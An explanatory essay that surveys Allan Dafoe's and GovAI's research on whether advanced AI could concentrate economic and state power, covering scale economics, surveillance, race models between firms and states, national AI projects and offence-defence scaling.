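# Allan Dafoe and GovAI on whether advanced AI will concentrate power

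## The 2018 research agenda and how AI could concentrate power

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who studies how artificial intelligence may change relations between states. He founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. Before turning to AI, he studied war at Yale University, where he worked on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for fighting, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*.

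GovAI traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016 and a programme at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe founded the centre itself in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-range risks to humanity, and it became independent in 2021. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its founding ten years back, which must count from the Yale group. Ben Garfinkel now leads GovAI, and Dafoe sits on its board. The Oxford Martin School and GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* both list Dafoe as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so he works for one of the companies whose market power he once proposed to study.

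Much of that study concerns whether advanced AI will concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands, and how far the process could go. The extreme case is unipolarity, an international order in which one state or coalition is far stronger than all others. Dafoe (2018) laid out the questions in *AI Governance*, a research agenda of just over fifty pages. He treats AI as a general purpose technology, which, like electricity, has many uses and prompts further inventions. The dangers he lists include oligopoly in world markets, stronger totalitarian rule, sudden shifts in national power, and strategic instability, meaning conditions that tempt states to build up arms, strike first or escalate a crisis. That instability is rooted in what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe.

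Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and compares the work to building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI can do and what it needs, as a builder would study the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers the competing aims of firms, governments and publics, who are like the city's developers and residents. "AI ideal governance" is like the city's master plan and covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough.

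He also names four sources of catastrophic risk. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could make totalitarian rule robust. Great powers could go to war, either to prevent a rival's rise or because machines escalate a crisis faster than people can manage. Superhuman systems could pursue aims that do not match human values. Competition could also gradually erode values, as competitors repeatedly have to choose between what they care about and what keeps them competitive. Concentrated power is the danger under totalitarianism, but the erosion of values is nearly the opposite problem, because nobody is powerful enough to end the competition. He therefore discusses dominance in the agenda as a possible remedy as well as a threat.

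### What Dafoe asks about dominance

The most direct passage on concentrated power comes at the end of Dafoe's discussion of how to escape an AI race, meaning competition in which the gains from being ahead lead rivals to trade away safety and other values. After treaties and international agencies, he raises other possible ways out as questions. He asks, "Could one side form a winning or encompassing coalition?" He also asks whether one or several of the racers could carry out "stabilization" of the world by themselves, without risking catastrophe. Stabilization is his term for preventing the development or use of world-destroying technology. He then refers the reader to the part on ideal governance for the desirable properties of a "candidate world hegemon".

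In that part, Dafoe describes institutions rather than a hegemonic state. They should provide security, guard against unaligned AI, and resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority. He suggests that an international AI coalition would ideally have a constitutional commitment to a common good, some means of assuring the publics and leaders of its member countries that it governs well, and a credible way of showing outsiders that it does not threaten them. He seems to use "hegemon" to mean whoever ends up holding the authority, whether a state, a coalition or an agency.

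Dafoe discusses conditions under which AI could concentrate power, but he does not forecast that a single power will come out on top, and the word "unipolar" does not appear in the agenda. He writes that a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to bring complete world domination, may be more likely where it helps to move first and attack is easier than defence. He also allows that a cooperating world of several powers might keep AI safe, "but it may require concentration of power and authority". His preface warns that a focus on extreme risks need not imply that they are probable.

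How far AI could concentrate power depends heavily on whether progress in AI could be sudden, broad and confined to one place. Dafoe lists ways it might be, including AI that speeds up AI research and a stock of idle computing power that a new algorithm suddenly makes useful. He also accepts the sceptics' main evidence, that technological progress tends to be gradual, uneven and spread across many places. His economic and political arguments do not depend on the answer. In a later essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he says that even mundane AI could make world markets more oligopolistic and repression cheaper. He adds that such structural risks, like the urban sprawl that followed the combustion engine, are hard to blame on any one person or group.

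### From low marginal costs to national champions

The economic argument starts with the high fixed cost of developing a digital product, which stays the same however many people use it. The marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more customer, is low. Average cost per user is the fixed cost divided by the number of users, plus the marginal cost. A producer with more customers therefore has a lower average cost, an advantage called returns to scale.

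Suppose, with invented figures, that developing an AI service costs $1 billion a year and serving each user costs $2. A firm with 100 million users spends $12 per user, $10 of it on development. A rival with 5 million users spends $202 per user, $200 of it on development. At a price of $20, the large firm makes $800 million a year and the small one loses $910 million. A firm needs about 56 million users to break even at that price ($1 billion divided by $18), so a market of 150 million people can support at most two such firms. If development costs tripled, the break-even point would rise to 167 million users, which is more than the whole market, and even a single firm serving everyone would have to charge $22 to break even.

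In an interview published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe also describes a loop that widens the gap over time. A company with customers collects their data, uses it to improve its algorithm, and attracts more customers with the better algorithm. He concludes that AI may be "a natural global oligopoly". In the agenda, he names companies that already seem to dominate their markets, with effectively one search engine (Google), one social network (Facebook) and one online marketplace (Amazon). He writes that such "superstar firms" plausibly help to explain why labour's share of national income has been falling. As AI brings more products into digital form, the same conditions spread to more of the economy, and a few firms could capture most of the value from AI services worldwide.

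The examples carry over to AI only partly. A social network is worth more to each member when more people join. Dafoe treats these network economies as a separate force from low marginal cost in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. (The chapter dates from 2022 and shares its main title with the agenda.) Someone who asks an AI model to draft a contract gains much less from the model's other users. The marginal cost of AI may also not be so low. Dafoe notes that training a model often takes orders of magnitude more computing power than deploying one instance of it. That is true of a single instance, but models that reason at length or act as agents consume computing power every time anyone uses them. If serving a heavy user costs $100 instead of $2, the large firm in the example spends $110 per user and the small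 one $300. The small firm's cost per user is then under three times the large firm's, down from seventeen times, so scale is still an advantage but a much smaller one.

Governments get involved because the profits go to particular countries. In 2017 Dafoe was already asking what a country such as France or Saudi Arabia would do if it wanted a share of the value but had no Google of its own. One answer is AI nationalism, in which states spend heavily to build and protect a national champion, as they once did with oil companies, car makers and aircraft manufacturers. China had already excluded Google and Facebook and built up its own firms. Dafoe worries that such policies could undo the liberal trading order, under which countries have expected to grow richer together.

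This last step, protection, works against unipolarity because it raises the number of firms that economies of scale had reduced. If the invented market of 150 million were split into two closed halves, each half could support one firm at the original development cost, at a price of a little over $15, leaving two champions under two governments. Market concentration would favour a single state only if the surviving firms were all in that state and others could not or would not shut them out. Dafoe thinks the economic analysis matters most while AI offers no strategic military benefit. Once it does, he expects the logic of security to dominate, or at least heavily shape, the economics.

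### Ruling without the consent of officers

Within a country, the argument concerns the people a ruler depends on, and it begins with surveillance. Search queries, emails, location signals and face recognition may soon reveal enough about people's behaviour, intentions and friendships that whoever can process the records gains power over the people in them. Profiles of individuals then make it easier to tailor persuasion and to find and disrupt opposition groups.

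A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd has needed soldiers willing to shoot and officers willing to pass on the order. Dafoe observes in the interview that many authoritarian governments fell because the army refused. Autonomous weapons would also remove this protection if their chain of command bypassed humans. In the Handbook chapter, he places this in a longer history in which ambassadors and ship's captains lost much of their independence once the telegraph and radio let the capital give them orders directly. He also cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's remark that information is the greatest asset in a coup, since its success often depends on when the incumbent learns of it. Good surveillance therefore helps protect a ruler against disloyal officers as well as the public.

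Dafoe also describes a slower way AI could concentrate power. He suggests that people may have gained liberty and comfort after the industrial revolution because states and employers needed them, as national power came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces more labour than it assists, and governments need less support from their citizens, this two-hundred-year trend could reverse. This claim seems more troubling because it would apply even to democracies that never buy autonomous weapons.

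Dafoe also acknowledges that AI could help counter the concentration of power. AI advisers could make it easier for citizens to take part in politics, and software could let voters make conditional promises, such as backing a third-party candidate if 40 per cent of the electorate will do the same. Cryptography might let the police search data for evidence of crime without reading the rest. In 2018 he expected capable advisers to arrive late, close to when AI can reason broadly across domains, and so after surveillance tools. That ordering has not held up well, since chatbots that can explain a bill or draft a petition reached the general public at the end of 2022. But governments can use the same chatbots as well as police records that citizens don't have.

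A government that no longer fears its own army may be harder to remove, but this does not make the state stronger against foreign rivals. The domestic mechanism affects world order mainly by changing what kind of government would hold a dominant position, if any state gained one, and how long that government could last.

### Information is hard to hold on to

In the Handbook chapter, Dafoe also makes a point that counts against the economic argument, which is that information is "hard to hold on to". He writes that merely learning that something can be done, or roughly how, may be enough to speed up a competitor's research dramatically. Many information services are difficult to sell without letting the buyer copy them. Stealing a digital file is also easy compared with stealing oil, provided that an employee is willing to help.

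In the invented example, imitation could erase the large firm's whole advantage of scale. If the small firm can imitate the large firm's product for $50 million, a twentieth of the original development cost, it spends $10 on development for each of its 5 million users. Adding $2 for service brings its total to $12 per user, the same as the large firm's.

Dafoe expects consumption to be more equal than income, even where a few firms keep the profits. Digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, so competition and public-interest services such as Wikipedia push their price towards zero. A billionaire and a median earner largely use the same maps, films and social networks. Citing research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Dafoe loosely estimates that free services are plausibly worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to a smartphone user.

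That is reassuring about welfare but much less so about power. Using the same map application as a billionaire gives nobody a say in what the application's owner does with the profits or the location data. Computing power also differs from information because a chip running one customer's job cannot run another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse access. A leaked model spreads knowledge but does not change who controls the data centres.

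### Strategic assets, and inventing against adopting

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has worked with GovAI, examine when a government should care who owns a technology. They argue that importance alone does not make an asset strategic. It must also produce large effects that firms or armed services ignore when they act for themselves, and those effects must be rivalrous, so that one nation's gain comes at the expense of others. They describe three ways this happens. Some assets reward early and sustained investment so heavily that latecomers struggle to enter. Others work like infrastructure and raise productivity across a whole economy or military. A third group creates dependence, because there are few suppliers and a hostile one could cut off the supply.

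AI plausibly fits all three descriptions, though how well it fits depends on how much its benefits spread to other countries. If rivals can copy a model within months, a state that subsidises its national champion is partly paying for other countries' progress. The case for treating AI as strategic then rests less on the model and more on resources that don't spread to rivals, such as chips, power supply and skilled people.

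Ding developed the point about skilled people further in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that national power depends more on how widely a country adopts a general purpose technology than on who invents it or who dominates the newest industry. Late in the nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through far more of its economy, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers, and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, many Americans feared Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan never overtook the United States, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers across American industry.

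If this holds for AI, a laboratory's lead of a few months is weak evidence of which state will be strongest in twenty years. Dafoe's own agenda gives a reason to doubt the analogy. When a capability costs much more to develop than to run, its owner can deploy it on a massive scale almost at once. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but a country might not need to train engineers before it can use software that does an engineer's work. Ding's history also covers economies over decades, and a rival facing a short-lived military advantage might not have decades to catch up.

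### How the arguments fare in 2026

Google was one of Dafoe's main examples of a company that is very hard to compete with. It had the customers, data and money that the loop requires. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman. But Axios's report on the change, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Google's search data evidently did not keep newcomers out of a neighbouring market.

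This is evidence against the stronger claim that incumbents keep a monopoly, but not against the oligopoly claim. There are still only a few leading firms, and some of them are financially linked. Google is an investor in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and Axios reported that Google will invest in the company that its departing chief scientist, Jeff Dean, is starting with several colleagues. The firm with the best model can therefore change within a year while some of the same owners continue to receive the profits.

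The rising cost of developing advanced AI pushes the industry towards fewer firms. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Very few companies could attempt an investment that large, and each rise in the cost of staying at the front has the same effect as the tripled development bill in the example.

Copying by rivals works against the concentration of power. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the details of that reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably on many tests. DeepSeek described its method and published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run it. This looks like what Dafoe described in 2022, when he said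 that a rival can speed up once it knows that something can be done. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

A three-month lag makes it hard to charge monopoly prices for any given capability for long. It does much less to limit an advantage that a state could use within those three months, such as in a cyber-attack. A downloaded model is also of little use on a large scale to anyone without the chips to run it.

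## Races between states and national AI projects

A state that could exploit a three-month lead has a reason to hurry, and so does any rival that fears such a lead. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe writes that the defining feature of a technology race is "large gains from relative advantage". He lists safety, transparency, accountability and democracy among the things that rivals may sacrifice for that advantage. He also suspects that AI will be safe only if developers are very cautious before deploying a powerful system, and competitors who fear coming second will be less cautious than is best.

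Competition does not always reduce caution. Parents pay more for a safe car seat, so manufacturers compete to make one. Competitors become less cautious when caution would slow them down and much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. The pressure is also weak when extra effort could not change who wins, as when one side is hopelessly behind. Military cyber operations could meet all the conditions under which competition reduces caution. In his 2022 Handbook chapter, Dafoe notes that speed may matter so much in these operations that nobody could wait for a human to approve each step. He also notes that militaries would want to deploy the AI systems involved on a large scale, so one unexpected behaviour could do widespread damage.

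### How much risk would rational leaders accept?

To estimate the danger, Dafoe starts from the war of attrition, a game in which two players bid by accepting growing losses until one concedes. In a nuclear crisis, the bids are levels of risk. Both players are rational, know the rules, and know that the other knows them. Dafoe cites a standard result that each player then expects to incur losses worth a third of the prize's expected value.

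The figure of one third comes from a simple case. Suppose two players each have their own value v for the prize, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each knows only their own. Each makes one sealed bid, and both pay what they bid (an all-pay auction). If a rival with value x bids b(x), a player who makes the same bid beats every rival with a value below x, so the chance of winning is x. The player's expected gain is vx − b(x), which is highest where v = b′(x). In equilibrium both players follow the same rule, so x = v and b′(v) = v, which gives a bid of v²/2. The average bid is therefore 1/6, a third of the prize's average value of 1/2.

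In a war of attrition, the winner stops paying as soon as the loser gives up. The average payment is still 1/6, but players set different limits, given by −v − ln(1 − v), where v is the value a player places on the prize. A player who values the prize at 0.5 gives up once the cost reaches 0.19. A player who values it at 0.9 holds on until 1.40, which is more than the prize is worth. This is rational because costs already paid can't be recovered and the rival might concede at any moment.

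Dafoe imagines a leader who thinks winning the race would improve on the status quo by as much as nuclear war would worsen it. He infers that such a leader "should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war".

This step treats an average loss as if it were the largest loss a leader would accept. Suppose that disaster is as bad as the average prize is good, and that risk builds up gradually while both sides hold on. The same equations then give an average risk of about 21 per cent by the time one side concedes. A leader who values the prize at the average would give up at about 32 per cent, so Dafoe's figure is nearly right for that leader, but only by coincidence. A leader who values it at 0.9 would hold on until the accumulated risk reached about 94 per cent. That leader would refuse any risk above 64 per cent in a single gamble for the same prize, but in a race the leader no longer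 counts the danger already survived. If values were uniformly distributed, two leaders this determined would meet in only one race in a hundred, but actual leaders' values may not follow that pattern.

Dafoe gives several reasons why a real race could be much worse than the model. Leaders may be new to this kind of contest, and inexperienced players make mistakes. Economists joke that the quick way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction for $10, because some bidders won't realise that all but one of them should stay out. Leaders may also be overconfident or value winning for its own sake, and one whose honour or regime is at stake may think backing down is worse than losing the prize. The risks are also new and unfamiliar. Because judgements of AI safety depend heavily on theory, each side may believe that its own programme is careful and the other's is reckless, and take more risks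 in response.

He adds that restraint is harder when neither side can see what risks the other is taking. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model this with two firms whose development of a technology could cause a disaster that wipes out both. Each firm can stop for good, but the danger ends only when both have stopped. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too.

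If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a limit. For example, if another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 8 per cent while its rival stood still, both firms stop by the time the risk of disaster reaches 8 per cent a year. If news of a stop arrives late, the firms are in a war of attrition, since each would like both to stop but does not want to stop first. With a long enough delay, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. With a short enough delay and some further conditions, both firms eventually stop, overshooting the limit by an amount of the same order as the delay. Separately, if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China, whose most sensitive programmes would presumably be harder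 to observe than a company's.

### Does a narrow lead make a race more dangerous?

The agenda calls the idea that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller plausible and important, and raises the question of whether this conclusion is robust. If it is true, a large lead for one side would reduce the risk of accidents while concentrating power.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that supports the idea. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as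 bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two payoffs are equal, which happens at s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40 per cent.

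Knowing other teams' capabilities can also add to the danger. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when every team's capability is public and 50 per cent when no team knows any capability, including its own. With five teams, the chances are 83 and 80 per cent.

By contrast, the agenda cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner as one where the race is most intense when the racers are far apart. Hörner's paper, *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), makes the more cautious claim that competition is not generally fiercest when firms are closest. In the model, a firm invests when it is far enough ahead to put its rival out of reach, and also when it is behind and fears that the rival will get away. But the model is about how hard firms compete to innovate, and a firm that works harder in it doesn't raise the chance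 of a shared catastrophe.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a GovAI working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) again assume that a disaster would harm both sides, and they let the state that is behind gamble on risky technology. Two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that knows enough can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one worked example, a state that is behind runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster each time it deploys its best technology. Once it has caught up, it can deploy something equally capable at a risk of 1 per cent.

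The laggard's choice depends on enmity and on the chance that its simpler technology would end the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. When the product of the two is high, the laggard gambles on the simpler technology, and a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. When the product is in a middle range, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and a tie is more dangerous. When the product is no more than twice the risk of a careful deployment, both states wait until they have mastered the technology. For example, if enmity is 0.1 and the simpler technology has a 13 per cent chance of ending the race, the product is 1.3 per cent. This is less than twice the 1 per cent risk of a careful deployment, so both states wait. The authors compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level have no need to cheat and those far behind give up, but one who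 is slightly behind might win by cutting a corner.

The proof requires a low risk from careful deployment, an intermediate risk from full deployment, and progress that is either slow enough or fast enough. The authors found a similar pattern numerically for many other values. They also assume that disaster is worse than losing, and that a laggard's chance of ending the race does not shrink as the leader pulls further ahead. The last assumption seems doubtful for AI if a leader can use its systems to block or disrupt a rival.

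The two models disagree because the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model can cause the disaster itself, while the runner-up in Armstrong and colleagues' model is dangerous only because it puts pressure on the leader, most of all when it is close behind. Neither model has been tested against history, so "a narrow lead is dangerous" is not a robust answer to the agenda's question. Reducing enmity is a safer recommendation because it never raises the risk in either model.

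Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful technology at every stage if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they can settle on holding it back. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, because the states would no longer hold back. Larger reductions eventually lower the overall risk again.

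### What competition selects

Even without a disaster, a race could do gradual harm through the "value erosion" that the agenda warns of. Dafoe illustrates this with a talking point that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up the company, Zuckerberg planned to answer that this would undermine a "key asset for America" and strengthen Chinese companies. Rivalry between states thus becomes an argument against breaking up a dominant company, which links the race to the market concentration that Dafoe fears at home.

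Dafoe argues more broadly that military and economic competition selects which technologies and institutions survive. He made this claim in a 2015 paper on technological determinism and again in a 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. People may choose freely among technologies and institutions, but those who choose uncompetitive ones lose influence. Autonomous weapons are a plausible example. According to the chapter, the US Department of Defense long preferred to keep a human in the loop, but even supporters of that policy conceded that human control is impossible where a weapon must respond instantly. If autonomous weapons win battles, a military that refuses them will eventually have to copy its rivals or accept a weaker position.

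One objection is that people's lives have improved despite centuries of competition. Dafoe replies that farming did not obviously make life better, and repeats that the gains since the industrial revolution may last only as long as states and employers need people. This shows that the trend could reverse, but not how strongly competition selects among states. Selection works quickly only when losers disappear or have to imitate the winners, and conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. The Soviet Union kept a less productive economic system for about seventy years. Dafoe himself points out that confident predictions of nuclear apocalypse were wrong, though he thinks the people who made them may have been right that great-power rivalry and ever more powerful technology cannot coexist for ever.

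### When governments take over

If leaders come to see AI as decisive for security, they may not want to leave it to companies. Dafoe asks in the agenda when states would take control of AI research, close it to outsiders, or "securitize" it, that is, treat it as a matter of national security. He asks which legal tools a government could use, how companies would respond, and whether this would happen before AI becomes transformative. He also asks what could trigger such a move, such as a "Sputnik moment" for the public or a private warning to leaders like the one Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent about the atomic bomb.

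The Sputnik case suggests that a government may not control when it responds to a rival's progress. US intelligence knew about Soviet progress before the satellite was launched in 1957, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade Americans that the launch was not significant. Within months, public alarm had reversed US technology policy and led to the creation of ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA.

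The agenda also contains an argument for secrecy. If a race is likely, and if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, it would "arguably be preferable" for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. Stafford and colleagues question the second condition, because restrictions that leave a hostile rival slightly behind could produce the kind of laggard that gambles. They consider whether other countries should help a laggard catch up or help the leader get too far ahead to catch, and conclude that reducing enmity may work better than either. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. They find that when the rewards of leading are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

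By 2022 Dafoe was warning that great powers might come to believe they were in a decisive race, as with nuclear technology in 1945, and rush into crash programmes or "AI Manhattan Projects". A national project, meaning a programme that a government runs or closely directs, would reduce the number of competitors within a country. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer competitors lowers the risk of disaster, but enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory, may be far higher between states than between companies. Suppose that four companies with enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with enmity of 1, and that capabilities again range from 0 to 1. The mergers would concentrate power within each country without making the race safer. The chance of disaster would stay at 50 per cent if no team knew any team's capability, even its own, and would rise from 61 to 67 per cent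 if capabilities were public.

National projects are not among the six main lines of research that GovAI reported for 2025, but events have made the subject less hypothetical. In November 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, led by the US Department of Energy. According to the Hamiltonian Journal, a publication of the Alexander Hamilton Society, the mission will combine the resources of 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and large scientific datasets in one AI research platform. The order calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it is more modest than that suggests, because a platform for scientific discovery does not put the companies that build the leading models under government command. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the more drastic case in which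 the US government directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, and sets out seven safety features that such a project would need to reduce its risks.

Gibbons (2026) criticizes the comparison with the atomic bomb, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Adam Thierer objects to state control more generally in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs.

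Dafoe, drawing on work with the historian Waqar Zaidi, lists several ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI has much greater civilian value, and the relevant skills and assets are spread more widely around the world, so secrecy would sacrifice more benefits and probably achieve less. Nuclear weapons also reached a plateau, because once a country can retaliate after any attack, its 300th warhead adds little. Dafoe gives this as the reason China kept a small arsenal for nearly six decades. Further progress in AI may keep bringing large strategic gains. While the Manhattan Project could finish once it had a working bomb, a national AI project might never reach a point where its government felt able to slow down.

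Bostrom has proposed an alternative he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI within a framework set by their government, and investors around the world could buy shares in them. Stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation would reassure foreign shareholders. He considers the model very imperfect but more inclusive and practical than a Manhattan Project, especially if AGI arrives soon. Shared ownership could lower hostility, because a rival country's citizens would profit from the winner's success. But the plan would spread power less reliably than wealth, and would do less to reassure the rival's generals, because the host government would still have the data centres on its territory and could seize them in a crisis.

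According to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, the race between the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, is likely to intensify as AGI gets closer. Even if this speeds up development, the race will not necessarily become more dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, faster progress would help if it brought a state sooner to the point where it had mastered the technology and could deploy it without risk, but would do harm if it gave a hostile state that was behind technology just good enough to risk deploying.

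## When more investment helps the attacker and when it helps the defender

A lead in AI is worth more to a state if attacking is easier than defending. Scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance, and they have mostly discussed it as a feature of an era's weapons, tactics and geography. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) instead study how the balance changes with the amount of investment. They ask whether the attacker does better or worse when both sides double what they put into a conflict.

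Some older definitions of the offence-defence balance imply that it stays the same as both sides invest more. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of spending at which the attacker wins. If $3 million of offence just beats $1 million of defence, the balance is 3:1, so $3 billion must also just beat $1 billion. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann avoided this in 1998 by comparing the attacker's costs with the forces the defender has deployed. Their ratio can change as those forces grow, though they did not point this out. Both definitions also treat victory as all or nothing, which suits a war of conquest better than a series of cyber-attacks that shuts down some power stations but not others.

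Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, which economists use to relate the efforts in a contest to its outcome. They write it as E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's expected degree of success. They derive two measures from it. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a given level of success. Success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success at a given ratio between the two investments. A higher number on either measure means an easier attack, and both can change as D grows. If a measure rises with investment at low levels and falls at high levels, they call the pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

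### Ten hidden flaws

Their cyber model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. The software has N flaws. Each side searches at random, and a unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. Suppose there are 10 flaws and both sides make the same effort. At an effort of 2, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender misses 80 per cent of them, so the attacker expects 1.6 zero days. At 5, the attacker expects 2.5. At 8, the attacker finds eight flaws but the defender misses only a fifth of them, so the number falls back to 1.6. At 10, the defender finds every flaw, which leaves the attacker with no zero days.

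The other measure, ratio-for-success, changes direction at the same point. When the defender's effort is 2, the attacker needs an effort of 1.25 to expect to find one zero day. The attacker needs 2 when the defender's effort is 5, and 5 when it is 8. Ratio-for-success, the defender's effort divided by the attacker's, therefore rises from 1.6 to 2.5 and then falls back to 1.6. Once the defender's effort passes 9, the attacker can't expect to find a zero day with any amount of searching.

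The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that a flaw found by a defender is unlikely to be one that an attacker has also found, so defensive searching achieves little. His argument holds in the model when effort is low. If each side finds one flaw in ten, a flaw found by one side has only a 10 per cent chance of being found by the other.

### Ten points on a border

The invasion model has a front with N points where an attack could come. There is a limit, M, to how much force either side can usefully pack into one point, and an attacker needs B times the defender's local strength to break through. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come and spreads its army evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can up to the limit. If aᵢ is the attacking force at point i, the force that gets through is the sum over all points of

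max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N))

Suppose there are 10 points, a 2:1 requirement and a limit of 1 per point. If both armies are of size 1, the attacker sends its whole army to one point, where the defender has only 0.1. Breaking through uses up twice that, so 0.8 gets through. With armies of 2, the attacker strikes two points and gets 0.6 through each, or 1.2 in total. The total is also 1.2 with armies of 3, then falls to 0.8 with armies of 4 and to zero with armies of 5. By then the defender has 0.5 at every point, so even a full-strength attack cannot outnumber it by more than two to one. A larger attacking army would not help, because the attacker still could not send more than 1 to any point.

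Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early part of this process gap exploitation and the later part defensive saturation. They illustrate the gap with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan of attack exploited that gap. They think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. But doubling both armies would not have changed how they organised their tanks. Germany had concentrated its tanks in fast independent divisions, while France tied more of its own to the infantry.

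The Normandy landings fit more closely. The Allies ran a long deception campaign that made the German army guard many possible landing places, and then concentrated on five beaches. They were close to the point where concentrating further would not have helped, as Sword Beach was already congested. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany might have been able to defend every plausible site in strength, while with much smaller forces the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything. A 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, which is far more complex and has several dozen parameters, also predicts OD-scaling in ground invasions.

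### Missiles, drones and other cases

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise from the two models to any conflict in which an attacker can choose among many routes. Four conditions are together enough for OD-scaling, though it can also occur without them:

- A defender who covers a route as fully as possible can stop nearly any attack along it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every route in this way.
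- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a route where it has much more coverage than the defender.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it succeeds on one.

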